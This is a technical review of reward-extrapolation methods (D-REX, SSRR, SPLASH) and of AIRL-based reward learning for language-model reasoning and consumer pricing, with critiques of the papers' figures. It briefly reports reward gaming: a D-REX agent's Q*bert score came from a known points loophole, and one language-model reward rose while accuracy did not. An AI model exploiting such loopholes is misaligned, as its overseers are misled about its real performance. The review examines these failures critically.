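Researchers have tested whether increasing noise makes behaviour steadily worse, and whether a reward fitted to this decline is also accurate for behaviour better than the demonstrator's. Most of the tests were simulations, but two small trials used physical machines.

### How performance falls as noise increases

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX's assumption that a cloned policy performs worse as more noise is added, using two simulated robots, Hopper and Half-Cheetah, and seven Atari games. They stopped training a reinforcement learning agent early to get a mediocre demonstrator, cloned it from one trajectory per robot or ten per game, and replaced more and more of the clone's actions with random ones. The average return fell almost steadily to that of a fully random policy. The set-up closely matches how D-REX works in practice, but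 the result describes averages over 5 or 20 runs, so a single noisy run can still earn a higher return than a less noisy one.

Chen and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the decline in return as noise increased on their ten Atari and robot tasks. They used policies that three reinforcement learning algorithms had trained to convergence on the ground-truth reward. The sigmoid's average R², the share of the variation in return that a curve accounts for, was 0.996. The curve implied by D-REX's loss averaged 0.812 and fitted some tasks much better than others.

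This comparison favours the sigmoid because its four parameters could fit almost any smooth decline across the Atari curves' five noise levels. The robot curves are better evidence because they have 20 levels. D-REX's rankings could still be correct with an R² of 0.812, since they depend only on the order of the returns.

The close fit suggests that the sigmoid is a reasonable shape for true returns. However, SSRR has to use AIRL's scores instead, and the fit is not evidence that those scores drop in the right place.

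### Accuracy of the learned rewards

Chen and colleagues next compared the total reward that SSRR and D-REX predicted for a trajectory with its true return. They used the noisy training trajectories and new ones from a soft actor-critic agent, recorded every 1,000 training steps so that they ranged from unskilled to skilled. They also gave both methods noisy trajectories from three sources, which helps separate the effect of SSRR's regression from that of Noisy-AIRL. The table shows mean correlations with the ground truth over five sets of trajectories.

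| Source of the noisy trajectories | Method | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-AIRL | SSRR | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.970 |
| Noisy-AIRL | D-REX | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |
| AIRL | SSRR | 0.917 | 0.813 | 0.615 |
| AIRL | D-REX | 0.895 | 0.797 | 0.335 |
| Behavioural cloning | SSRR | 0.883 | −0.050 | 0.649 |
| Behavioural cloning | D-REX | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |

The full version of SSRR, in the first row, has the highest correlation on every task, but the reasons differ by task. On Hopper, the source of the trajectories matters most. Ranking and regression both fail with a cloned policy and reach about 0.8 with AIRL's policy, while switching from ranking to regression adds only 0.02 to 0.06. This fits the idea that a cloned policy recovers poorly from random actions, since a one-legged robot falls over easily. On Half-Cheetah, every combination works fairly well.

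On Ant, neither SSRR nor adding noise during AIRL's training is enough by itself. SSRR does little better than D-REX when both use cloned trajectories, and using plain AIRL instead of cloning doesn't improve it. Adding noise during AIRL's training raises SSRR from 0.615 to 0.970 but lowers D-REX from 0.335 to 0.199. Only SSRR uses the initial reward estimate, so its gain probably comes from more accurate scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that cloned trajectories on Ant might happen to suit D-REX's ranking rule better.

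Two details complicate the comparison. SSRR's reward network receives the state and the action, while D-REX's formula uses only the state, so some of the difference may come from the extra input. SSRR also needs an initial reward to score its trajectories. Behavioural cloning doesn't produce one, and Chen and colleagues don't specify what they used instead. If they used AIRL's reward, the SSRR row for cloning doesn't test SSRR without AIRL.

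The paper's introduction lists D-REX's correlation on Hopper as 0.797, but the table gives this result for D-REX with AIRL trajectories. The original D-REX uses cloning and scored −0.023. The abstract's average of about 0.75 for earlier work includes the AIRL result, and the average falls to 0.48 with the table's cloning figures. The text also claims that SSRR is more accurate with every source of trajectories, but it is slightly less accurate than D-REX on Hopper with cloning, where neither reward is useful.

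### Policies trained on the learned rewards

Chen and colleagues then used soft actor-critic to train new policies on the learned rewards and scored these policies by the ground-truth reward. The percentages compare each policy's score with that of the average demonstration.

| Task | Demonstrations | Average demonstrated return | D-REX | SSRR with Noisy-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 1 | 1085 | 1619 (149%) | 2853 (263%) |
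| Hopper | 4 | 1130 | 1574 (139%) | 3298 (292%) |
| Ant | 10 | 1157 | 2185 (189%) | 3944 (341%) |

The introduction's figures differ from the table's here too. The introduction gives SSRR's improvement on Ant as 141%, but the table implies 241%, and it swaps D-REX's improvements on Hopper and Ant. The paper's stated average improvement of 199% matches the table.

SSRR clearly beat its demonstrators, but Chen and colleagues had stopped training those agents early, after only 36,000 steps on Half-Cheetah. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that fully trained agents earn returns of 15,948 on Half-Cheetah and 6,766 on Ant, in slightly newer versions of the tasks. By this rough comparison, SSRR's policies earned 18% of a fully trained agent's return on Half-Cheetah and 58% on Ant.

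The table also lacks a score for AIRL's own policy, which may already have been better than the demonstrations, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from extrapolation. The table doesn't report how much results vary between training runs either.

For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained policies on whichever of five rewards correlated best with the ground truth. This choice probably made little difference to SSRR, since its five correlations had a standard deviation of at most 0.025 on any task. It may have helped D-REX more, because D-REX's correlations on Hopper with cloning had a standard deviation of 0.129.

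The experiments also ran without the usual rule that ends an episode when Hopper or Ant becomes "unhealthy", for example by falling. This makes the test stricter, because a constant reward can no longer be mistaken for an accurate one.

The stricter rule may also explain why D-REX did worse here than in its original paper. Brown and colleagues reported a return of 2072 on Hopper, twice the demonstrations' average, and don't mention disabling the rule. In the same experiment GAIL, which isn't designed to extrapolate, scored 2700, perhaps because its reward was always positive and so it learned to stay upright. Brown and colleagues did compare D-REX with a constant reward in the Atari games, where D-REX did better in every game except Pong.

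D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of its nine tasks. On Half-Cheetah it scored 973, although the only demonstration scored 188 and the cloned policy scored −116. On Beam Rider it scored 7,220, compared with 2,216 for the best demonstration. Its score of 22,544 on Q\*bert came from a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. On Pong it scored −9.5, far below the demonstrations' average of 3.7. Each D-REX score comes from the best of three training runs, judged by the ground-truth reward, so a typical run may be worse.

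### Degrading the policy without noise

In 2021, Chen and colleagues compared random actions with their alternative, a series of deliberately weakened AIRL policies.

| How they degraded the policy | Half-Cheetah: correlation | Half-Cheetah: return | Ant: correlation | Ant: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4968 | 0.816 | 944 |
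| Heavier weight penalty | 0.996 | 8022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| Random actions (SSRR with Noisy-AIRL) | 0.941 | 2853 | 0.970 | 3944 |

On Half-Cheetah, the heavier weight penalty produced a policy with more than six times the return of the best demonstration. On Ant, all three alternatives did worse than the average demonstration, which scored 1298. Their scores are also suspiciously similar. If the task kept its usual bonus of 1 per upright step, a robot could earn about this much by standing almost still for 1,000 steps.

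The table shows that correlation can be a poor guide to how well the resulting policy performs. With fewer demonstrations, the Half-Cheetah reward had almost the same correlation as SSRR's, but its policy earned a fifth as much. The correlation covers trajectories from the whole range of skill, so it can be high even if the reward is inaccurate for the few behaviours an optimiser ends up choosing. The listed correlations are also averages over five trials, whereas each policy used the reward from the best trial.

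The returns in the last row are the same as in the 2020 paper, but the listed demonstrations differ. The 2020 paper used one Half-Cheetah demonstration with a return of 1085, while the 2021 paper lists an average of 803 and a best of 1246. The methods may therefore have learned from different data. The 2021 paper also doesn't measure how much experience each method needs, although its title promises greater sample efficiency.

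### A table-tennis stroke

In their 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues also ran a trial on a physical robot. A ball feeder sent balls at a fixed speed and angle to a Sawyer robot arm with seven joints, and two cameras tracked each ball. The researchers guided the arm by hand through five topspin strokes that were slow, had little spin and only narrowly cleared the net.

The SSRR researchers had to change the noise for this task because the robot takes joint speeds as commands, and they could not replace these with uniformly random speeds. Instead, they added up to eight random Gaussian disturbances to each joint's commands, which kept the movement smooth. They report that the strokes clearly got worse as they added more disturbances. SSRR therefore doesn't depend on one type of noise, but someone has to find a type that suits the robot.

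| Average measurement | 5 demonstrations | 5 AIRL strokes | 10 successful SSRR strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return speed (pixels per second) | 122.8 | 107.1 | 162.0 |
| Downward acceleration (pixels per second²) | 319.0 | 331.0 | 363.6 |
| SSRR's learned reward | 61.8 | 73.7 | 86.3 |

SSRR's successful strokes returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations. Its policy succeeded on 75% of attempts, compared with 20% for AIRL's. This suggests extrapolation can work on real hardware with only a few demonstrations. The trial did not include D-REX, so it can't show whether SSRR's regression was necessary.

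The speed comparison leaves out SSRR's failures. All five demonstrations cleared the net, so the learned stroke was faster but less reliable than the demonstrator's. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts behind the success rates, so 20% could mean one success in five.

The third measure in the table is weak evidence of skill because SSRR trained its policy to maximise that reward. A high score shows that the training worked, but the reward could still be wrong.

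Spin is harder to assess. Topspin makes the ball drop faster, so Chen and colleagues measured it by the ball's downward acceleration, which rose by 14%. In the abstract, however, they claim 40% more topspin. They may have subtracted the effect of gravity to get this figure, but they don't show the calculation.

The p-values reported for SSRR against the demonstrations also appear too low. They are below 0.01 for both speed and acceleration after correction for multiple comparisons, but recalculating from the published averages and standard deviations gives between 0.07 and 0.10 for speed and about 0.02 for acceleration. The evidence is therefore stronger for extra spin than for extra speed, and both results come from one stroke against one kind of ball.

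### Playing capture the flag

Walking robots repeat the same movement, so a short segment represents the whole task. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin et al., 2025) tested D-REX on a longer task, a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of two boats. People provided the demonstrations by choosing high-level actions such as "attack" and "guard", and they won 47 of 50 games.

In this game, D-REX's rankings can contradict the score. When D-REX compares two segments, the one from the less noisy trajectory must start at the same time as the other or later. If a team loses two games, and loses the noisier one more heavily, D-REX can rank the end of the less noisy game, when the team is already losing, above the start of the noisier one, when the score is still level.

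SPLASH compares whole games and discards any pair in which the noisier game had the better score or result. It also requires the reward to be higher at the end of a won game than at the start of any game, and lower at the end of a lost one. To test extrapolation, Crowley and colleagues trained SPLASH and D-REX on games with at least 50% noise, then tested them on less noisy games. SPLASH's predictions followed the true scores more closely, and its reward rose and fell as each team scored, while D-REX's fluctuated without a clear pattern. These results appear only as plots.

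SPLASH had more information than D-REX, because it used the actual scores to choose its training pairs. Some of its advantage may come from these scores, which SSRR and D-REX are meant to do without. Crowley and colleagues don't report how many pairs they discarded, which would have directly measured how often more noise led to a better game.

They also ran three games with real boats on the Charles River in Boston, with one win, one loss and one draw against a hand-written opponent. They argue that these games show SPLASH can learn accurate rewards for realistic tasks. But the boats followed the policy cloned from the human players, and no policy in the paper was trained on the learned reward. The games are evidence that the cloned policy works outside the simulator, but they don't test reward learning.

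Crowley and colleagues also criticise SSRR, arguing that its adversarial step takes a lot of computation and tends to work poorly on complex inputs, and that choosing a sigmoid in advance may bias the result. They didn't run SSRR, so their experiment doesn't test either objection.

### Does noise always make behaviour worse?

Pan and colleagues object that a steady decline in performance with added noise "may not hold in more complex domains". They give no example and don't test D-REX or SSRR, so this is a reasonable doubt but not a finding. The simulated tests of D-REX and SSRR don't rule it out, because the demonstrators were partially trained agents that already did better than chance. None was systematically mistaken in the way the maze demonstrator is, whose performance improves with noise.

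Pan and colleagues' experiments are relevant to the first step of SSRR, which runs adversarial imitation on all the demonstrations at once. They built datasets from six simulated demonstrators, each mixing the behaviour of a fully trained agent with that of a poor one. In one Ant dataset, half the actions came from the good agent and the average return was 4016. GAIL scored only 1387 when trained on this mixture, close to the poor agent's 1266, but 5660 when trained on only the good half. AIRL trains in a similar way, so a mixed group of demonstrators might also give SSRR a poor starting policy.

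Pan and colleagues' own method estimates which actions came from the good agent and learns mainly from those. It scored 6085 on the same mixture, and 5932 when only 10% of the actions were good. The method needs some good behaviour in the data, and it didn't surpass the good agent's 6766. It also depended on knowing roughly how much of the data was good. When Pan and colleagues set this share to 20% instead of the correct 10%, the score fell to 1757.

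Instead of using noise, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies which rewards remain possible when the user declares a limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. Human comparisons between trajectories can further narrow the set of possible rewards. The user has to justify the limit, whereas D-REX and SSRR users have to justify their assumption that noise worsens behaviour. Testing that assumption directly requires running noisy policies and having someone judge the results, which is the work that automatic ranking was meant to avoid.

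## Uses on language models and on records of human choices

In the simulated tasks, researchers could compare a learned reward with one they had written themselves. That comparison is impossible for the steps of a mathematical argument, or for a reader's decision to buy the next episode of a serial, because nobody has the true reward. However, a program can mark the final answer of a mathematical argument right or wrong, and both adaptations of AIRL to language models rely heavily on such answers.

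### Scoring the steps of a solution

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually solves hard problems better if it writes out its reasoning first. Developers often train this reasoning by rewarding correct final answers, but that doesn't show which step of a failed solution went wrong. A *process reward model* scores every step. Training one normally requires a label for each step, and these labels are expensive to collect.

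Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, learn a process reward model without step labels. The state is the question together with the steps written so far, and the action is the next step. The discriminator is

D = exp f(q, c₁…cᵢ) / ( exp f(q, c₁…cᵢ) + π(cᵢ | q, c₁…cᵢ₋₁) ),

where q is the question, cᵢ is the i-th step, and f is a copy of the language model altered to output a single number. The learned reward is the log-odds, f − log π. This is AIRL's single-step formula without the later division of f into a reward g and a shaping term.

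The model supplies its own demonstrations. It writes several solutions to each question, a program checks the final answers, and the correct solutions go into a replay buffer as reference data. The buffer takes in new correct solutions throughout training.

The policy maximises a weighted sum of two objectives. One uses the discriminator's reward for each step. The other is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares several solutions to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Here a solution scores 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

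Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 141,000 mathematical questions and 19,000 programming tasks. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly without search.

| Benchmark | Questions | Before training | AIRL-S | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 30 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 83 | 33.7 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
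| MATH500 (mathematics) | 500 | 72.0 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 198 | 32.5 | 40.2 | 43.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 81.7 | 85.1 | 90.2 |
| LeetCode (programming) | 180 | 47.4 | 54.4 | 60.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 776 | 28.0 | 31.3 | 44.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 427 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| Average | | 48.9 | 57.5 | 57.0 |

The AIRL-S paper describes its result as matching GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The averages do match, but AIRL-S leads only in mathematics and trails on science and all four programming benchmarks. The paper also reports a 15-point lead over s1.1-7B, which imitates worked solutions from a stronger model, and takes this as evidence that learned rewards work better than imitation. However, s1.1-7B is a weak baseline. It learned from only about 1,000 examples and averages 42.2, below the model it started from.

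Changing the weights on the two objectives gives a better idea of what AIRL contributes.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 33.7 | 79.4 |
| GRPO only | 76.6 | 54.2 | 81.6 |
| AIRL's reward only | 79.4 | 57.8 | 80.7 |
| Both, with equal weight | 80.2 | 59.0 | 83.3 |

The combination correctly answers 18 more of the 500 MATH500 questions than GRPO alone, and four more of the 83 AMC questions. Most of the improvement on AMC therefore comes from rewarding correct answers. Even the version without GRPO depends on answer checking, because only correct solutions enter the buffer.

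### What the step reward measures

Because the reference solutions are the policy's own successes, the ideal discriminator has a simple interpretation. Let p₀ be the policy's chance of answering a question correctly before it writes anything, and pᵢ its chance after step i. By Bayes' rule, a correct solution is pᵢ/p₀ times as likely as an average one to begin with those i steps. If all the references come from the current policy, the ideal reward is therefore

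f − log π = log( pᵢ / p₀ ).

If the policy solves a question half the time and a mistake cuts its chance of success to 10%, the reward for that step is log 0.2 = −1.61. If a step instead raises the chance from 50% to 90%, the reward is 0.59. The reward estimates how likely the solution is to end correctly. It can't show what a demonstrator valued, because there is no separate demonstrator.

This also explains why Jin and colleagues can keep f − log π. It shrinks to zero in ordinary AIRL, but here it does so only on questions that the policy always answers correctly.

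The formula makes the discriminator's task harder. A step of 40 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.22 per token has a log π of about −9, and a step twice as long has one of about −18. The network f has to match these large numbers closely enough for f − log π to recover a signal of −1.61 or 0.59, whereas an unstructured classifier would only need to learn the signal.

Dropping the shaping term probably does little harm. The term is meant to help the reward transfer to new dynamics, and here the dynamics never change, since writing a step always produces the same text with that step added. AIRL's theorem wouldn't apply in any case, because its decomposability condition fails. Each partial solution has exactly one predecessor, so two partial solutions share a predecessor only if they differ in just their last step. Jin and colleagues claim that their reward transfers, meaning that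 it can score solutions from other models.

Jin and colleagues test this by having a model write many solutions and using the reward to choose an answer. Each solution's score is its lowest step reward, and the answer with the highest total score across its solutions is chosen. Shaping matters again here, because it can move reward between steps and so change the lowest reward without changing the sum. If the scores are negative, each additional solution that reaches an answer lowers that answer's total. Jin and colleagues find that adding scores works better than taking the single best solution, so their implementation presumably converts the scores to positive numbers first.

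With 64 solutions per question, the AIRL-S reward beat two existing process reward models by an average of 2.4 and 1.4 points across four generating models and the three mathematics benchmarks. The most demanding transfer was to a weaker model built on Mistral-7B, which scored 28.6 on MATH500 by itself. Using the AIRL-S reward to choose among 64 of its solutions raised the score to 46.6, but the other three reward models raised it to between 42.2 and 44.2, so most of the gain comes from having 64 solutions to choose from. Jin and colleagues don't specify which model's probabilities they use for log π when another model wrote the solution.

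When every method started from the same Qwen model, AIRL-S without search averaged 55.3 on the mathematics benchmarks, 4.6 points above the best alternative. Three extra correct answers on AIME account for 3.3 of those points.

### Learning from expert reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces R-AIRL, which learns from solutions written by experts. Its discriminator is an ordinary classifier that gives each token a probability D based on the text up to that point. Unlike AIRL's, the discriminator's formula does not include the policy's probabilities or a shaping term. The reward is log D − log(1 − D).

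A classifier like this would normally end up at D = 1/2, as in GAIL. R-AIRL avoids that by changing the labels. The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any policy solutions that reach the same final answer. The negative examples are the policy's other solutions and corrupted copies of the expert's solutions. For arithmetic, the corruption flips a plus or minus sign, changes a number, or swaps the final answer with an intermediate result. For multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT writes a plausible argument for each wrong option.

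Fanconi and colleagues introduced these labels because a classifier that only separates the expert from the policy can succeed by recognising the expert's writing style. In a test on school arithmetic with a 3-billion-parameter model, the policy answered 31% of questions correctly without the rule about matching answers and 56% with it. Adding the corrupted solutions barely changed this figure, but the gain from using the reward to choose among several solutions rose from 8 points to as much as 18. The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 without either change to 0.54 with both.

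The R-AIRL paper describes the method as needing no external verifier, which is strictly true because the answers come from the demonstrations. But on benchmarks where the expert's answer is the correct one, comparing a solution with that answer in effect checks whether the solution is right. R-AIRL could not apply the same rule to an essay or a conversation, where two good responses may have nothing in common that a program can match.

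The main experiments used GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU-Pro (difficult questions from many subjects) and MedReason (medical questions). People wrote the demonstrations for GSM8K, and language models wrote those for the other two. The table compares R-AIRL with supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning applied to a language model, and with reinforcement learning on a reward for correct answers. The R-AIRL results are for the version that scores only the last token.

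| Dataset | Model | Supervised fine-tuning | R-AIRL | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
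| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beats fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases, but only the gains on GSM8K exceed the margins of error, which are about two points either way. The table has no scores for the models before training, so some of the gap on GSM8K may be there because fine-tuning made them worse, as imitation seems to have done to s1.1-7B. Fanconi and colleagues also chose which version of each trained model to keep by its accuracy on validation questions, which requires an answer key.

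Scoring only the last token usually worked best. The learned reward then applies to the finished solution, so it is close to a reward for correct answers. When the classifier scored every token, the Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on GSM8K was only 38.4%. In some such runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not. Scoring every token also gave the policy no token-level feedback, because the training rule averages the token rewards over a solution and reinforces every token by the same amount.

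To keep the classifier stable, Fanconi and colleagues train it for 250 steps before the policy starts to learn, then update it three times for every policy update. They also keep the 50 most recent batches of examples in a replay buffer to guard against forgetting. Fu and colleagues saved old samples for the same reason. In AIRL-S, the buffer instead holds the reference solutions and serves as the set of demonstrations.

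The finished reward can also be used to choose among solutions. Picking the best of 16 this way beat a random choice in 26 of 27 combinations of dataset, model and scoring method. The largest gain, 17.4 points, raised the damaged Qwen2.5 model to 55.7%, still far below the 85.8% that the last-token version reached without selection. Tests on solutions written by a different, fine-tuned model give stronger evidence. Selection improved results in all 18 of those combinations, by up to 13 points, including those where the reward came from a different subject.

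Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether the reward can locate mistakes. They changed one operator or number in a correct arithmetic solution and checked whether the reward's sharpest drop came within one token of the change. With the Llama model, it did in 66% of cases, compared with 12% expected by chance. But the classifier had trained on the same kinds of alteration, so it may be detecting inserted errors rather than faulty reasoning. The paper gives only individual examples for mistakes that models make on their own.

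### A critic without AIRL's formula

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) drop the formula in *Escaping the Verifier*. Their critic is a language model that reads an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them in writing, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns a reward when the critic picks wrongly, and a smaller one for a tie. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method raised accuracy on the DeepMath benchmark to 57.5%. The best alternative without answer checking reached 49.3%, and training with answer checking reached 66.2%.

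The method also works where no program can check an answer. GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred poems from the trained model to the expert's 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for supervised fine-tuning. However, the method learns to compare answers and doesn't score a single answer or step on its own. Removing the replay buffer, which also mattered in R-AIRL, lowered a smaller model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 35.4%. These three papers use different benchmarks and don't isolate AIRL's formula, so they provide no evidence that the formula itself helps language models.

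### Choices that carry a price

Records of human choices usually lack even a correct answer, and many involve purchases. A state-only reward can account for a price only by including it in the reward for the state that the purchase leads to, so if a platform makes a serial episode free after readers have been paying for it, the learned reward still deducts the old price.

Effort causes the same error. A teacher may seldom write comments on homework because writing them takes so long, and a state-only reward inferred from this behavior would assign a low value to pupils having comments.

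A reward that depends on the action avoids this error but needs an anchor action to remove the ambiguity of shaping. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues that builds such an anchor into AIRL for serial fiction and television, where people pay for one episode at a time. The anchor is the decision to leave, which has a reward of zero and leads to an absorbing state, from which no one returns. The shaping function h is also zero in that state.

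AIRL's formula then becomes easy to solve. At the optimum, log π(a|s) = g(s, a) + γh(s') − h(s). For the decision to leave, g and h(s') are both zero, so

h(s) = −log π(leave | s).

The share of readers who leave therefore determines the value of each state, and the reward for buying follows by substitution:

g(s, buy) = log π(buy | s) + h(s) − γh(s').

If a serial has two episodes, and 80% of readers buy the first and half of those buy the second, then h is −log 0.2 = 1.609 before the first episode and −log 0.5 = 0.693 before the second. With γ = 0.9, the reward for buying, net of what the price is worth to the reader, is −0.223 + 1.609 − 0.624 = 0.76 for the first episode and 0 for the second.

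If a discount on the second episode raises its reward by 0.5, the model predicts that purchases of that episode will rise from 50% to 62%. Purchases of the first will also rise, from 80% to 84%, because it leads to the second, which now has a higher reward.

### What the study of serials found

Lee and colleagues used neural networks to estimate rewards from the text of the chapters, while allowing readers to differ in ways the data don't record. They used these rewards to predict the effects of other pricing schemes, including one that lets readers wait for free access. According to Rawat and Rust, the model predicts that free access helps readers with a high willingness to pay get through weaker episodes, which can increase their later purchases. It also predicts more revenue if the platform charges for the most engaging episodes and leaves weaker ones free.

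AIRL suits this problem because it learns from the episodes that came next. Other methods would need a model of how readers expect a story to continue, and Rawat and Rust consider such a model hard to specify. However, readers pay for the next episode without knowing what happens in it. This makes the transitions random from their point of view, so AIRL's formula is only approximate.

The predictions can also depend on what leaving is worth. If readers who leave or finish the two-episode serial go on to something else worth 5 rather than 0, the same purchase data imply a reward for buying that is 0.5 higher for each episode. The predicted effect of the discount is still 62% and 84%. But the prediction changes for a scheme in which readers who reach the second episode may wait one period and then decide at the lower price. The model predicts that 55% of them will wait if leaving is worth 0,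 and 42% if it is worth 5, because waiting also delays whatever they would do next.

Rawat and Rust cite results by Kalouptsidi and others showing that some predictions hold even when the data don't fully determine the reward. The predicted effect of the discount is an example, because the discount changes the reward by a known amount and doesn't change the possible transitions. Waiting for access adds a new transition, so its predicted effect is less reliable.

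The calculation also requires the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.5, the same purchases would imply a reward of 1.04 for the first episode instead of 0.76. Economists often assume a value for γ, although Rawat and Rust note that the data can determine it under certain restrictions on the reward.

Many human decisions have no natural anchor, meaning an action with an obvious reward of zero. A teacher in the middle of a lesson can explain, ask a question or wait, but each takes effort and affects the pupils. Her choices also depend on what she believes the pupils understand, which a record of the lesson may not include. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers could infer beliefs because the reward was clearly 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The researchers used the direction of each serve to estimate how the player thought it affected the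 chance of winning. A researcher studying the teacher would have to assume either her reward or her beliefs to infer the other.

### Judging a reward without the true one

Researchers most often test a reward learned from human records by checking whether it predicts choices that weren't used to learn it. Rawat and Rust report that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in a held-out sample. This is good evidence about the model's policy but not about its reward, since shaped rewards and rewards based on a wrong anchor predict the same choices.

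Another option is to measure whether the reward is useful. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn route preferences, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. For language models, the usual measure is the share of correct answers. A reward can score well on this measure without distinguishing good reasoning from bad, since both AIRL-S and R-AIRL count a solution as positive even if it reaches the right answer through faulty steps. Human raters could grade the steps of such solutions, which would test the step rewards directly but require the labels these methods were designed to avoid.

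Economists most want to predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, whose tax on new cars has long been among the world's highest and has varied little. Gillingham and colleagues used car owners' behaviour under that tax to estimate their preferences, without using AIRL. They then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most people better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Such a model is valuable because the tax has varied so little, but for the same reason there is little past data to check its prediction against.

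An experiment can provide that check if the candidate rewards predict different results. If the platform in the serial example tried the discount and 62% of readers bought the second episode, both values of leaving would fit the result. Offering readers the chance to wait would distinguish between the two values.
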